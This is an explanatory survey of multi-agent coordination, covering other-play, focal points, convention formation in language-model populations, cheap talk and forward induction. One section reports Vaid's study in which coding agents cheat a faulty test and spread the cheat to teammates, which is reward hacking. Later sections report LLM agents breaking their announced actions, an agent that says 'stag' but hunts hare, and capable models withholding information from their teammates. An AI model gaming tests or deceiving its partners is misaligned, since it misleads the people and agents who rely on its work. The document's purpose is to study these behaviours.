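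Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so its performance with them poorly predicted its performance with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem by testing how well zero-shot methods hold up when implementation details change.

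### When nothing distinguishes the options

If all ten levers give the same reward, Other-Play has no basis for choosing one. In the left-or-right game, the best it can do is toss a coin. Two such agents match half the time. Self-play agents in cross-play also match half the time on average, because half the pairs always match and the rest never do.

Randomness in training can have the same effect. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) links strong entropy bonuses to strategies that treat equivalent options alike. Under the formula used earlier for the stag hunt, each agent in the left-or-right game picks left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(2p − 1)/T)), where p is the probability that its partner picks left. When T is above 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both agents to pick left or right with equal probability.

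Other-Play also requires someone to list a game's symmetries in advance, which is easy for card colours but hard for most real tasks. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents instead search for relabellings that preserve the scores of the best self-play strategies. Agents that searched independently still coordinated better in cross-play. A developer can also apply the discovered relabellings to a trained agent to make its play less dependent on labels before it plays with unfamiliar partners.

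Off-belief learning, from 2021, is another way to prevent private codes. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference strategy had chosen them. If that strategy acts at random, a hint that a card is blue can only mean that the card is blue. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that such methods all work by suppressing conventions, and that the game's symmetries limit what Other-Play can achieve. Its method gives agents a signal from their situation, namely what they are both attending to. Two agents that can each tell they are looking at the same lever have a reason to pull it, even if all ten levers are identical.

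### Learning the local convention

A newcomer often joins a group that already has a convention. A driver arriving in a new country only needs to find out which side people drive on. In the left-or-right game, seeing a consistent partner's choice once raises a player's expected score from 1/2 to 1.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, built a training method on this idea. The agent practises by self-play in a simulation, where it maximises its reward plus the log-probability, weighted by λ, that its strategy assigns to a small sample of moves observed in the real group. The sample is too small for the agent to learn the whole game by imitation, but it only has to steer the agent toward the group's equilibrium, and the agent learns the rest of its strategy through self-play. This works because Lerer and Peysakhovich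 assume that the group is playing some equilibrium, which rules out most of the strategies that would fit so few observations.

They proved a version of this for a simplified learning process. In games where one player's move toward a convention gives the other more reason to follow it, starting the learners from the observed moves never shrinks the convention's basin of attraction and can enlarge it. Forcing agents to match the observed moves throughout training is riskier because it can create new stable outcomes. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that matches them. If one agent must always choose A, four agents on B and one on A becomes a stable outcome, though it wasn't one before. Reducing the weight λ to zero during training avoids this in theory, but a constant weight worked well enough in the experiments.

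In one experiment, ten simulated drivers crossed a grid to reach their goals. Agents from separate self-play runs learned to drive on different sides of the road, and agents from incompatible runs earned less together. With a few observations per driver, the combined method came close to the reward of agents that had trained together, while imitation alone did not. In a stag hunt, it found the group's convention even though ordinary self-play very rarely did. The method depends on there being a stable convention to observe, so two newcomers who meet with no established group around them have nothing to copy.

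### Focal points

People who can't communicate often manage to coordinate anyway. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These are focal points, options that players converge on because they stand out rather than because they offer a higher payoff. In Schelling's account, each person looks for the choice that the other will expect them to make, knowing that the other is doing the same. The clue can come from a name, a picture or a shared history, which is the kind of information that Other-Play discards.

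A focal point can settle the battle of the sexes even though it favours one side. If A stands out, the first agent should pick it as long as it sees more than a 1/4 chance that the second will. The second agent, which prefers B, should pick A only if it sees more than a 3/4 chance that the first will. If both pick A, the second gets 1, which is better than the 3/4 it expects in the mixed equilibrium. In chicken, two agents that both find "insist" salient will collide, so the clue has to give the players different roles, as "whoever arrived first goes first" does.

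To measure how well a group coordinates, researchers use the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen members made the same choice. If mⱼ of n people choose option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if 50 people face five options and split 30, 10, 5, 5 and 0, the sum is 870 + 90 + 20 + 20 = 1,000, and dividing by 50 × 49 = 2,450 gives 0.41. Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 2.04. Random choices average 1 on this scale, and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

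### What stands out to a language model

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used this index to compare more than 20 models with people. The human data come from experiments by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 participants and 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. Participants either picked an option freely, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

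The main comparison pools the answers of seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The models agreed more than people did when picking freely. Their lead narrowed in the other two tasks. In Amsterdam they stayed level with people, and in Nottingham they fell clearly behind. But Aharon and colleagues also report the index within single families, and there the models look better. The Nottingham scores were:

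| Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess the partner's pick | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Part of the Nottingham deficit is a cross-play problem, because models from one family agree with each other more than with models from another. The rows, unlike the totals, also show that people almost double their score when they switch from picking to coordinating, while the models' scores hardly change. The models seem to agree mostly because they are alike, and much less because they think about what a partner would choose.

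Asked to choose champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money. They scored 4.33, against 1.46 when picking freely, while the models scored 2.71 when trying to coordinate and 2.8 when not. Given five times of the week, people chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

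Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then defaulted to the first option in the list, which does not help when the partner may see a different order. Longer reasoning also produced more obscure candidates. For example, when asked to consider local culture, the model sometimes chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. Reasoning helps a player find reasons for an option, but coordination needs a reason that the partner will also find, so a longer search can make the two less likely to choose the same option.

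A "culture" prompt, which told the model that it was in Nottingham with a partner from Nottingham, did much more, raising the pooled score above the human level. Telling a model to look for distinctive options, or giving it a list of properties that make options stand out, had little effect. With the "culture" prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about times of the week and scored 4.74. However, in the guessing and coordinating tasks, this prompt also makes the partner a human, while the standard instructions describe the partner as another language model. The gain may therefore come partly from the model knowing whom it is supposed to match.

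A high index also doesn't mean that a model would match a person. Given the choice of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to coordinate favoured Florida and scored 2.88. Models prompted to look for the odd one out scored 2.86 by choosing Ontario, the only option outside the United States. A mixed pair would usually have failed to coordinate. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-oss-120B with human answers to the Nottingham coordination questions, the index fell by 0.87 compared with people alone. The "culture" prompt reduced this loss to 0.49, and reduced the Amsterdam loss from 0.54 to 0.09.

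They also tested a game with conflicting interests. Two players look at a board with scattered discs and, without communicating, assign each disc to one player or the other. If they agree, the player they chose gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Every way of dividing the discs is an equilibrium, so five discs give 32 equilibria. A natural focal point is to assign each disc to the nearer player. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like an agent that follows this rule. The two sides together earned 60.8, compared with 51.5 when people played each other.

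In the same position, a greedy agent that claimed every disc earned 37.5, more than the model's 29.1, while the human side lost 11.1. The human choices were recorded, so they couldn't change in response to the agent's greed. When two greedy agents played each other, each lost 20.8, much as both drivers lose in Chicken when neither yields.

### How conventions form in a population

A group can also build a convention from scratch through repeated meetings. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. Whole populations still settled on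 a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models, and then kept to it indefinitely.

Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when their models showed no preference on the first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents react to mixed experience. In one two-letter game, an agent that had failed first with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed first with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. The bias appears only once agents have a history, so testing a single agent at the start of the game would miss it.

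Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended this to much larger groups by recording a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and simulating from those. As a population grows, chance matters less, and above a certain size the same word wins every time. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winning word can also depend on the model. Given the words "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although the individual agents started with nearly identical tendencies. This is a small example of Clifton's worry about separately trained populations, and it arose without anyone deliberately training the groups apart.

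Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that models may be reproducing an experiment they have read about rather than negotiating. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve small open models, ten of which formed conventions. In five of those ten, the agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings by choosing the first name in the list, which they had all seen in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list for each agent, the five models still agreed but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test can detect a convention. A standard simulation without language models took about 2,076. These agents therefore do adjust to one another, but they start close to agreement because copies of one model tend to favor the same names. Populations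 that mix models from different developers would start further from agreement.

A minority that always sticks to an alternative can also overturn a convention. In human experiments, this takes about a quarter of the group. Bin Tareaf estimated tipping points for seven models, which were 20 per cent for two of them and 30 per cent or more for the other five. In two further models, even a minority of 40 per cent did not overturn the convention.

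### A habit that harms the owner

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating on programming tests, a habit that matters to people outside the group, unlike the choice of letter in a naming game. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to cheat the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

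Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each and no "accepted" labels. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

A cheat passes the test whatever the other agents do, so strictly speaking this isn't a coordination game. Agents may copy the cheat because they see in the record that it works, or because they take the label as permission. Vaid's experiments support both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label matters, but most agents still copied. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

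Once the habit had official approval, honest agents struggled to stop it. After a teammate's warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82 per cent did if it had already been accepted. Not every model picked up the habit. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also depended on what agents could still see. Agents that had met an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

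## Talking before play: when costless messages help

Agents that have no shared convention can try to agree on one by talking before they play. Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing, binds no one and leaves the payoffs unchanged, so an agent can announce "stag" and then hunt hare without any penalty. (Messages that cost something to send can reveal more, and promises that someone can enforce change the game itself.)

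Agents that can talk before play will not necessarily do so usefully. If an agent expects its partner to ignore whatever it says, it may as well choose its messages at random, and then the partner is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Messages can affect play only if the listener has some reason to believe the speaker.

### Two tests of a message

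In a 1996 survey of cheap talk, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin described two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed does best by doing what it said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the statement is true.

Suppose the first agent in the battle of the sexes says "I will pick A". If the second agent believes this and picks A, the first earns 3 by picking A and 0 by picking B, so the statement is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because if the first agent planned to pick B, it would want the second to pick B too, and the lie would lead the second to pick A instead.

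| Game | Statement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | "I will pick my favourite" | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No |
| Chicken | "I will insist" | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | "I will cooperate" | No | No |

In Chicken, even an agent that plans to yield benefits if its partner expects it to insist, because it gets 2 if the partner yields and only 1 if the partner insists. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent always does better by betraying, but it also does better when its partner cooperates, so it has an incentive to promise cooperation and then betray.

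### When each side wants its own way

If only the first agent in the battle of the sexes can speak, it says "A", both pick A, and the first agent gets the better share. Coordination is harder if both speak at once, because each may name its own favourite. Farrell analysed this problem in 1987 with the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. His model assumes that players follow their messages when the messages agree on an equilibrium, and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium.

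In the battle of the sexes, that fallback is worth 3/4 to each agent. If the other agent names its own favourite with probability s, an agent that does the same expects 3s/4 + 3(1 − s), and one that concedes by naming the other's favourite expects s + 3(1 − s)/4. These are equal at s = 0.9, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent names its own favourite 90 per cent of the time. Talking raises the chance of a match from 37.5 per cent to about 49 per cent and each agent's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.975. If the agents can talk again after a disagreement, the payoff rises to 0.9997, but further rounds never raise it above 1, the payoff an agent gets when both choose the other's favourite.

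The agents can do much better if they use their messages to toss a coin. Each says "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. If the words match, both pick A, and if they differ, both pick B. If either agent chooses its word at random, the toss is fair whatever the other says, so neither can rig it. The agents now always make the same choice, and each has an expected payoff of 2. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart used lotteries of this kind in their 2003 analysis of long conversations.

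But the agents have to know the code beforehand. If one thinks that matching words mean B, they will fail to coordinate every time. For agents from different developers, talking therefore replaces one coordination problem with another. Still, developers may find it easier to publish a standard for coin tosses than to agree on who should get the 3.

### Aumann's objection

Aumann argued in 1990 that cheap talk isn't enough to secure the best outcome in the stag hunt, even though the players agree on what that outcome is. A hunter who says "stag" and expects the other to believe it should keep its word, because it earns 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare. But a hunter who has decided on hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because it then earns 3 instead of 2, so it will say "stag" too.

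If hunters say "stag" whatever they intend, a listener learns nothing from hearing it. A listener that was 50 per cent sure the other hunter would choose stag is still 50 per cent sure afterwards. That is below the 2/3 it needs to choose stag itself, so it takes the hare. Even sincere promises therefore don't change what either hunter believes. The problem is worse in Aumann's own example, where each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both are cautious. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the cautious player gets 8. A player therefore needs to be 87.5 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before it does so itself.

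However, messages can help even when some speakers lie. Suppose that half of all hunters intend to hunt hare, and that a fraction h of these admit it while the rest say "stag". A listener who hears "stag" should then put a probability of 1/(2 − h) on the speaker meaning it. This probability exceeds 2/3 when h is above 1/2, so talk can work even if nearly half of the hare hunters lie, provided the listener knows roughly how common lying is.

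Aumann's argument also assumes that the speaker has already decided to hunt hare and sends the message only to influence the other player. If the speaker decides after talking, a speaker who expects to persuade the other player has a reason to choose stag. The objection then applies only to speakers who doubt that they will be believed, and exchanging messages might remove that doubt. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but still expected talk to help hunters coordinate on stag.

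### What people do

Gary Charness tested the point about timing in 2000, using a game with the structure of Aumann's example. When senders chose their message before their action, they mostly promised to cooperate and kept the promise, and receivers mostly believed them. When senders chose their action first, coordination was much worse. The payoffs and available messages were the same in both versions, so people seem to treat a promise made before a decision as part of making that decision.

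Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton varied the payoffs instead in 2001. In one of their games, a player who took the safe option earned the same whatever the other player did. In another, as in Aumann's example, that player gained if the other took the risk. Messages moved play toward the better equilibrium, but agreements were more fragile when a player who chose the safe option could gain by lying. Aumann was right that this incentive matters, but it doesn't make talk useless. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* extends the evidence to a stag hunt whose payoffs students had to learn through repeated play.

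People also respond to promises from machines. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 a round if both cooperated and 17 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, the betrayer earned 37 and the other player 0. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. With that much repetition, the choice between always betraying and grim trigger is a stag hunt, as it was for the pricing agents. A player who always betrays averages 21 a round against grim trigger and 17 against another constant betrayer. Aumann's objection therefore applies, because even a player who plans to betray wants its partner to expect cooperation.

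A single chat before the first round nevertheless raised people's cooperation with the AI from 49 to 84 per cent. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. Cooperation is easier in this game than in the stag hunt above, because grim trigger is the better choice for anyone at least 28 per cent sure that the partner is using it. GPT-5.2 also opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten even when it couldn't chat, so the chat gave people more confidence in a partner that was already trustworthy. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but after a betrayal they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

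### One word in a four-player hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou's *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested cheap talk between language models in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0 and each hare hunter gets 3. An agent that thinks each of the other three will independently hunt stag with probability p should hunt stag if p³ is above 0.3, which means p is above about 0.67. That is almost the same threshold as in the two-player game.

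The players were four open models from different developers, all now old. None of the agents hunted stag without messages, but 96.7 per cent did when each could first broadcast a single word. Most messages in successful rounds were "stag", which worked better than vaguer words such as "together". Groups of two pairs from the same model family hunted stag 52.2 per cent of the time even without messages, and always did with them.

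Madmoun and Lahlou's abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings reports a rise from 0 to 48.3 per cent, but the latest version of the study gives 96.7 per cent without explaining the change. The later figure is twice the earlier one, so they may have corrected how they counted choices, but that is a guess. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up with the same rules and the same four models, supports the higher figure. With a one-word channel, its agents hunted stag 89 per cent of the time, and all four did so in 77 per cent of rounds. Lahlou worked on both studies, so the follow-up isn't an independent replication.

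The starting point of 0 per cent is also unusual. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? (2026)* found that newer models playing each other chose stag at high rates without exchanging messages. Claude still chose stag at least half the time when told that its partner had nothing in common with it. Messages help less when models already expect the good outcome.

A more serious limitation is that hunting hare always earns 3 points in the four-player game. An agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing if the others hunt stag, so it has no reason to mislead them. Aumann's objection depends on the extra point that a hare hunter gets from a trusting partner, which this game omits. The game is closer to the easier of Clark, Kay and Sefton's games. The result shows that these models can use a word to agree on an outcome that is best for all of them, but not that they would send honest messages or trust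 one another's messages if they could gain by lying.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried one-word messages in a game where players' interests conflict. Each of four players could put tokens into a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so a giver got back only 0.4 of each token. Players could then pay to punish one another. Talking raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but cut average payoffs by almost a third, because other players exploited and punished agents that signalled good intentions. When the pot was multiplied by 4, givers got back each token in full, and agents that talked contributed everything.

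### A liar in the group

El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four hunters with a program that always said "stag" but always hunted hare. In the first round, the other agents chose stag 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 43 per cent in the second round and stayed between 27 and 43 per cent for the rest of the five-round game. With two such programs, the share of stag choices fell from 100 to 23 per cent in a single round.

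El Mir and colleagues treat the collapse as a security vulnerability, and a single agent can wreck a plan that needs everyone. But once the others know that one hunter always takes the hare, they should hunt hare too. It is stranger that some agents kept hunting stag. Qwen and Llama usually did so and averaged 0.45 a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42. In the fifth round of one game, after four betrayals, Qwen still read the others' friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust.

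A second program always said "stag" but hunted hare half the time. It averaged 2.64 a round, against 2.37 for the other agents. El Mir and colleagues conclude that it was profiting from its deception, but it would have earned 3 a round by hunting hare every time, whatever it said. Since lying can't benefit a player in this game, the experiments measure how well agents cope with a partner that is unreliable for no reason, and we still need a test in which the liar has something to gain.

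### Agents that know they cannot hear everyone

In another set of experiments there was no liar, but some agents couldn't hear all the others. In the ring, each agent heard its two neighbours. In the star, one central agent heard everyone and the rest heard only the centre. El Mir and colleagues explained these limits to some groups and imposed them on others without saying so. The agents chose stag this often:

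| Who hears whom | Limits explained | Limits hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 82% | 100% |
| Ring | 35% | 100% |
| Star | 24% | 88% |

Agents in the two rings heard the same number of messages, so lost information alone can't explain the collapse. An agent that trusts the two neighbours it heard needs only 30 per cent confidence in the third player to make stag worthwhile. But it may doubt how that player and its neighbours will react to the messages they didn't hear. If it expects any of them to retreat to hare, it should choose hare too, and they can reason the same way about it.

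The prompts differed in other ways that could have produced part of the effect. They also told agents that knew about the limits to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked them, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The prompts for the other groups left out the number of players, and those agents never saw the past actions of players they couldn't hear. An agent in the hidden ring could reasonably think it was in a group of three and had heard from everyone. Hiding the limits may therefore have worked by giving the agents a false belief, which wouldn't last if they could find out how many others there were.

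Short messages can also make behaviour less steady in networks. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, studied four small models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and measured how far the average cooperation rate deviated from a smooth trend. In pairs, one-sentence messages made behaviour steadier in 20 of 24 combinations of model and scenario, though steady behaviour can include consistent betrayal. In networks of 50 agents, two of the models were less steady with single-word messages than with no messages on at least one type of network. These effects were small, but they fit the finding that "stag" works better than "together", because a listener with many partners has more chances to misread a vague word.

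### Plans, announcements and actions

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models do what they announce when doing otherwise might benefit them. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do after hearing all the announcements. The table gives the share of choices that differed from the agent's own announcement when all five agents used the same model.

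| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: a shared bill rewards ordering the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar: going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons: the lake collapses if the total catch is too high | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: everyone loses unless someone gives up a small gain | 29% | 62% | 66% |
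| Public goods: a shared pot rewards those who keep their tokens | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link: rewards depend on whoever makes the least effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

When agents did not do what they announced, they had often planned not to. In the cases with the highest rates, more than 90 per cent of broken announcements matched a deviation already written in the private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where fewer than 5 per cent of its broken announcements were planned. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these plans may not reflect what drives a model's choice. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

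Promises can also defeat their own purpose in that game. If one agent says it will volunteer and the rest believe it, they can safely decline, and the first agent must then follow through to avoid losing 5. But if everyone promises to volunteer, each agent can expect someone else to do it. In the first round, 98 per cent of the Llama agents promised to volunteer, but none did, so all of them lost 5.

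### Does honesty follow shared interest?

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982, in a model where an informed sender advises a receiver, that messages can carry more information when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned. Of the six games Shi and colleagues' agents played, the weakest-link game gives them the least reason to lie. Each agent picks an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. An agent planning a low effort gains nothing if others work harder, just as a hare hunter in the four-player stag hunt gains nothing if others hunt stag. Averaged over the three models, agents broke their word 13 per cent of the time in the weakest-link game and between 44 and 74 per cent of the time in the other five.

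The overall pattern therefore fits the theory, but several results don't. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish but almost always ordered the cheap one, which was the cooperative choice. At the El Farol bar, they nearly always said they would go and then stayed at home. The claim might make sense as a bluff to keep others out, but because the agents who made it didn't go either, the bar stayed empty and two agents a round missed a payoff of 10. In the tragedy of the commons, where each agent would like the others to catch less, the same agents did what they had said 90 per cent of the time.

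How often agents break their word is also an imperfect measure of how much their messages reveal. If an agent always did the opposite of what it said, a listener who knew this could predict its actions perfectly. GPT-5.2 promised to order the cheap dish every time, so its promises gave no clue to when it might behave differently. In theory, messages reveal little when interests conflict, and this can be true whether agents lie often or never.

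Honest agents don't necessarily reach good outcomes either. In the weakest-link game, Claude agents always kept their word and earned the maximum of 5 a round, while GPT-5.2 agents kept theirs 85 per cent of the time and earned 0.62. In the public goods game, both models began by breaking almost every announcement and were honest at least 90 per cent of the time by the end. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 over the game. GPT-5.2's ended at 5.03, about what agents earn if nobody contributes, because its agents had learned to announce that they would give almost nothing and then do so.

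### Models that treat announcements differently

In groups of mixed models, the same announcements led to very unequal payoffs. A lone Llama agent with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while each of the others earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 against their 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments and responds to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If so, an agent can announce that it will order the cheap dish, get Llama to order that dish too, and then order the expensive one itself.

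If the other four diners always order the expensive dish, the fifth earns −1.8 with the cheap dish and 2 with the expensive one. On that assumption, the averages imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude, compared with nearly every round among its own copies. Llama thus partly protected itself against the other models, but it would have earned more by always ordering the expensive dish.

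It is less clear whether different readings of announcements caused the losses. Shi and colleagues measured how often each side's actions matched what the other side had announced. Llama's actions matched GPT-5.2's announcements slightly more often (52 per cent) than GPT-5.2's matched Llama's (43 per cent), as their explanation predicts. But with Claude, where Llama lost most, Llama's actions matched Claude's announcements 55 per cent of the time and Claude's matched Llama's 80 per cent. A general tendency to choose the cheap dish could produce the same losses without any misunderstanding. The disadvantage also depended on the group's make-up. When two Llama agents dined with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents about 1.5.

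Claude and GPT-5.2 had no such trouble with each other. At first both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust ratings of each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2, although both would have earned 3 if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

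Even agents with identical interests may fail to tell each other what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where sharing information was free and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that couldn't help from those that could but didn't. They found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

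## What a forgone option reveals: forward induction

Forward induction means reading a player's earlier move as a deliberate choice that reveals what it intends to do next. An agent that turns down a sure payoff must expect to earn more by playing on, and often only some ways of playing could earn it that much, so turning down the payoff can reveal more than cheap talk does. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) traces the idea to Elon Kohlberg, who proposed it in 1981 as a test that any self-enforcing equilibrium should pass. Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens built it into a broader theory of stable equilibria in 1986.

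Backward induction starts with the last stage, working out what the players would do if it were a separate game, and then finds the best earlier moves given that result. How the players reached the last stage therefore doesn't affect how they play it, whereas under forward induction it can.

### Turning down a sure 2

Suppose the first agent in the battle of the sexes can end the game by taking a guaranteed payoff of 2, which leaves the second agent with nothing. If it enters instead, both agents choose between A and B as before. The example and its payoffs come from van Damme's *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* (1989). The table shows the first agent's payoffs.

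| First agent's plan | Second picks A | Second picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payoff | 2 | 2 |
| Enter and pick A | 3 | 0 |
| Enter and pick B | 0 | 1 |

If the first agent enters and then picks B, it earns at most 1, which is less than the 2 it gave up by entering. A second agent that sees it enter should therefore expect it to pick A. The second agent then picks A too, because it earns 1 if they both pick A and 0 if they don't match. The first agent can foresee this, so it enters and gets 3.

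Backward induction doesn't settle whether the first agent should enter. It should enter if the agents would match on A in the last stage, but take the 2 if they would match on B or play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 3/4. Forward induction rules out the outcomes in which the first agent takes the 2, because they require the second agent to think that the first might pick B after entering.

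The argument works for any sure payoff between 1 and 3, as long as the second agent knows what the first one turned down. If the option were worth only 0.5, the first agent might enter and settle for B, so the second agent could infer nothing from its entry.

Entering is still risky because it beats the guaranteed 2 only if the first agent is more than 2/3 sure that the second will respond with A. If the option were worth 1.1, the same inference would hold, but the first agent would need to be only 37 per cent sure.

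### Options in the stag hunt and Chicken

In the stag hunt, a hunter who turns down an option worth 3.5 must be planning to hunt stag, since hare can never pay that much. The other hunter should then hunt stag too. A hunter who turns down an option worth 2.5 might still plan to take the hare, which pays 3 if the other hunter goes for stag. Turning down the option and taking the hare is the best plan for a hunter who thinks the chance that the other goes for stag is between 1/2 and 2/3.

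The exact cut-off for the value of the forgone option is 8/3. Hunting hare yields more than that only if the other hunter is more than 2/3 likely to hunt stag, and then hunting stag yields even more. When the option is worth more than 8/3, forward induction therefore selects stag, even though hare is risk dominant. But a hunter who turns down 3.5 has to be at least 87.5 per cent sure that the other has followed this reasoning.

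In Chicken, a sure 2 is enough. An agent that turns it down and then yields can't earn more than 2, and it earns only 1 if the other insists. Entry therefore signals that the agent will insist, and the other agent does better to yield. (Any option worth more than 1.5 has the same effect, because yielding earns more than that only when insisting would earn more still.)

### Burning money

An agent may be able to signal its intentions even without an outside option, provided that it can visibly destroy some of its own payoff. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, and van Damme independently analysed games that begin with such a choice. Suppose the first agent in the battle of the sexes can burn 1 unit before play, and the second agent sees whether it does. The argument has five steps:

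1. Burning and then picking B earns at most 0. Without burning, the agent can guarantee itself an average of 3/4 by picking A a quarter of the time. It would therefore never burn and then pick B.
2. If the second agent sees the first one burn, it expects A and picks A.
3. The first agent can now count on 2 by burning and picking A. Keeping the unit and picking B earns at most 1, so it would never do that either.
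4. If the second agent sees the first one keep its unit, it expects A and picks A.
5. The first agent keeps its unit, picks A and gets 3.

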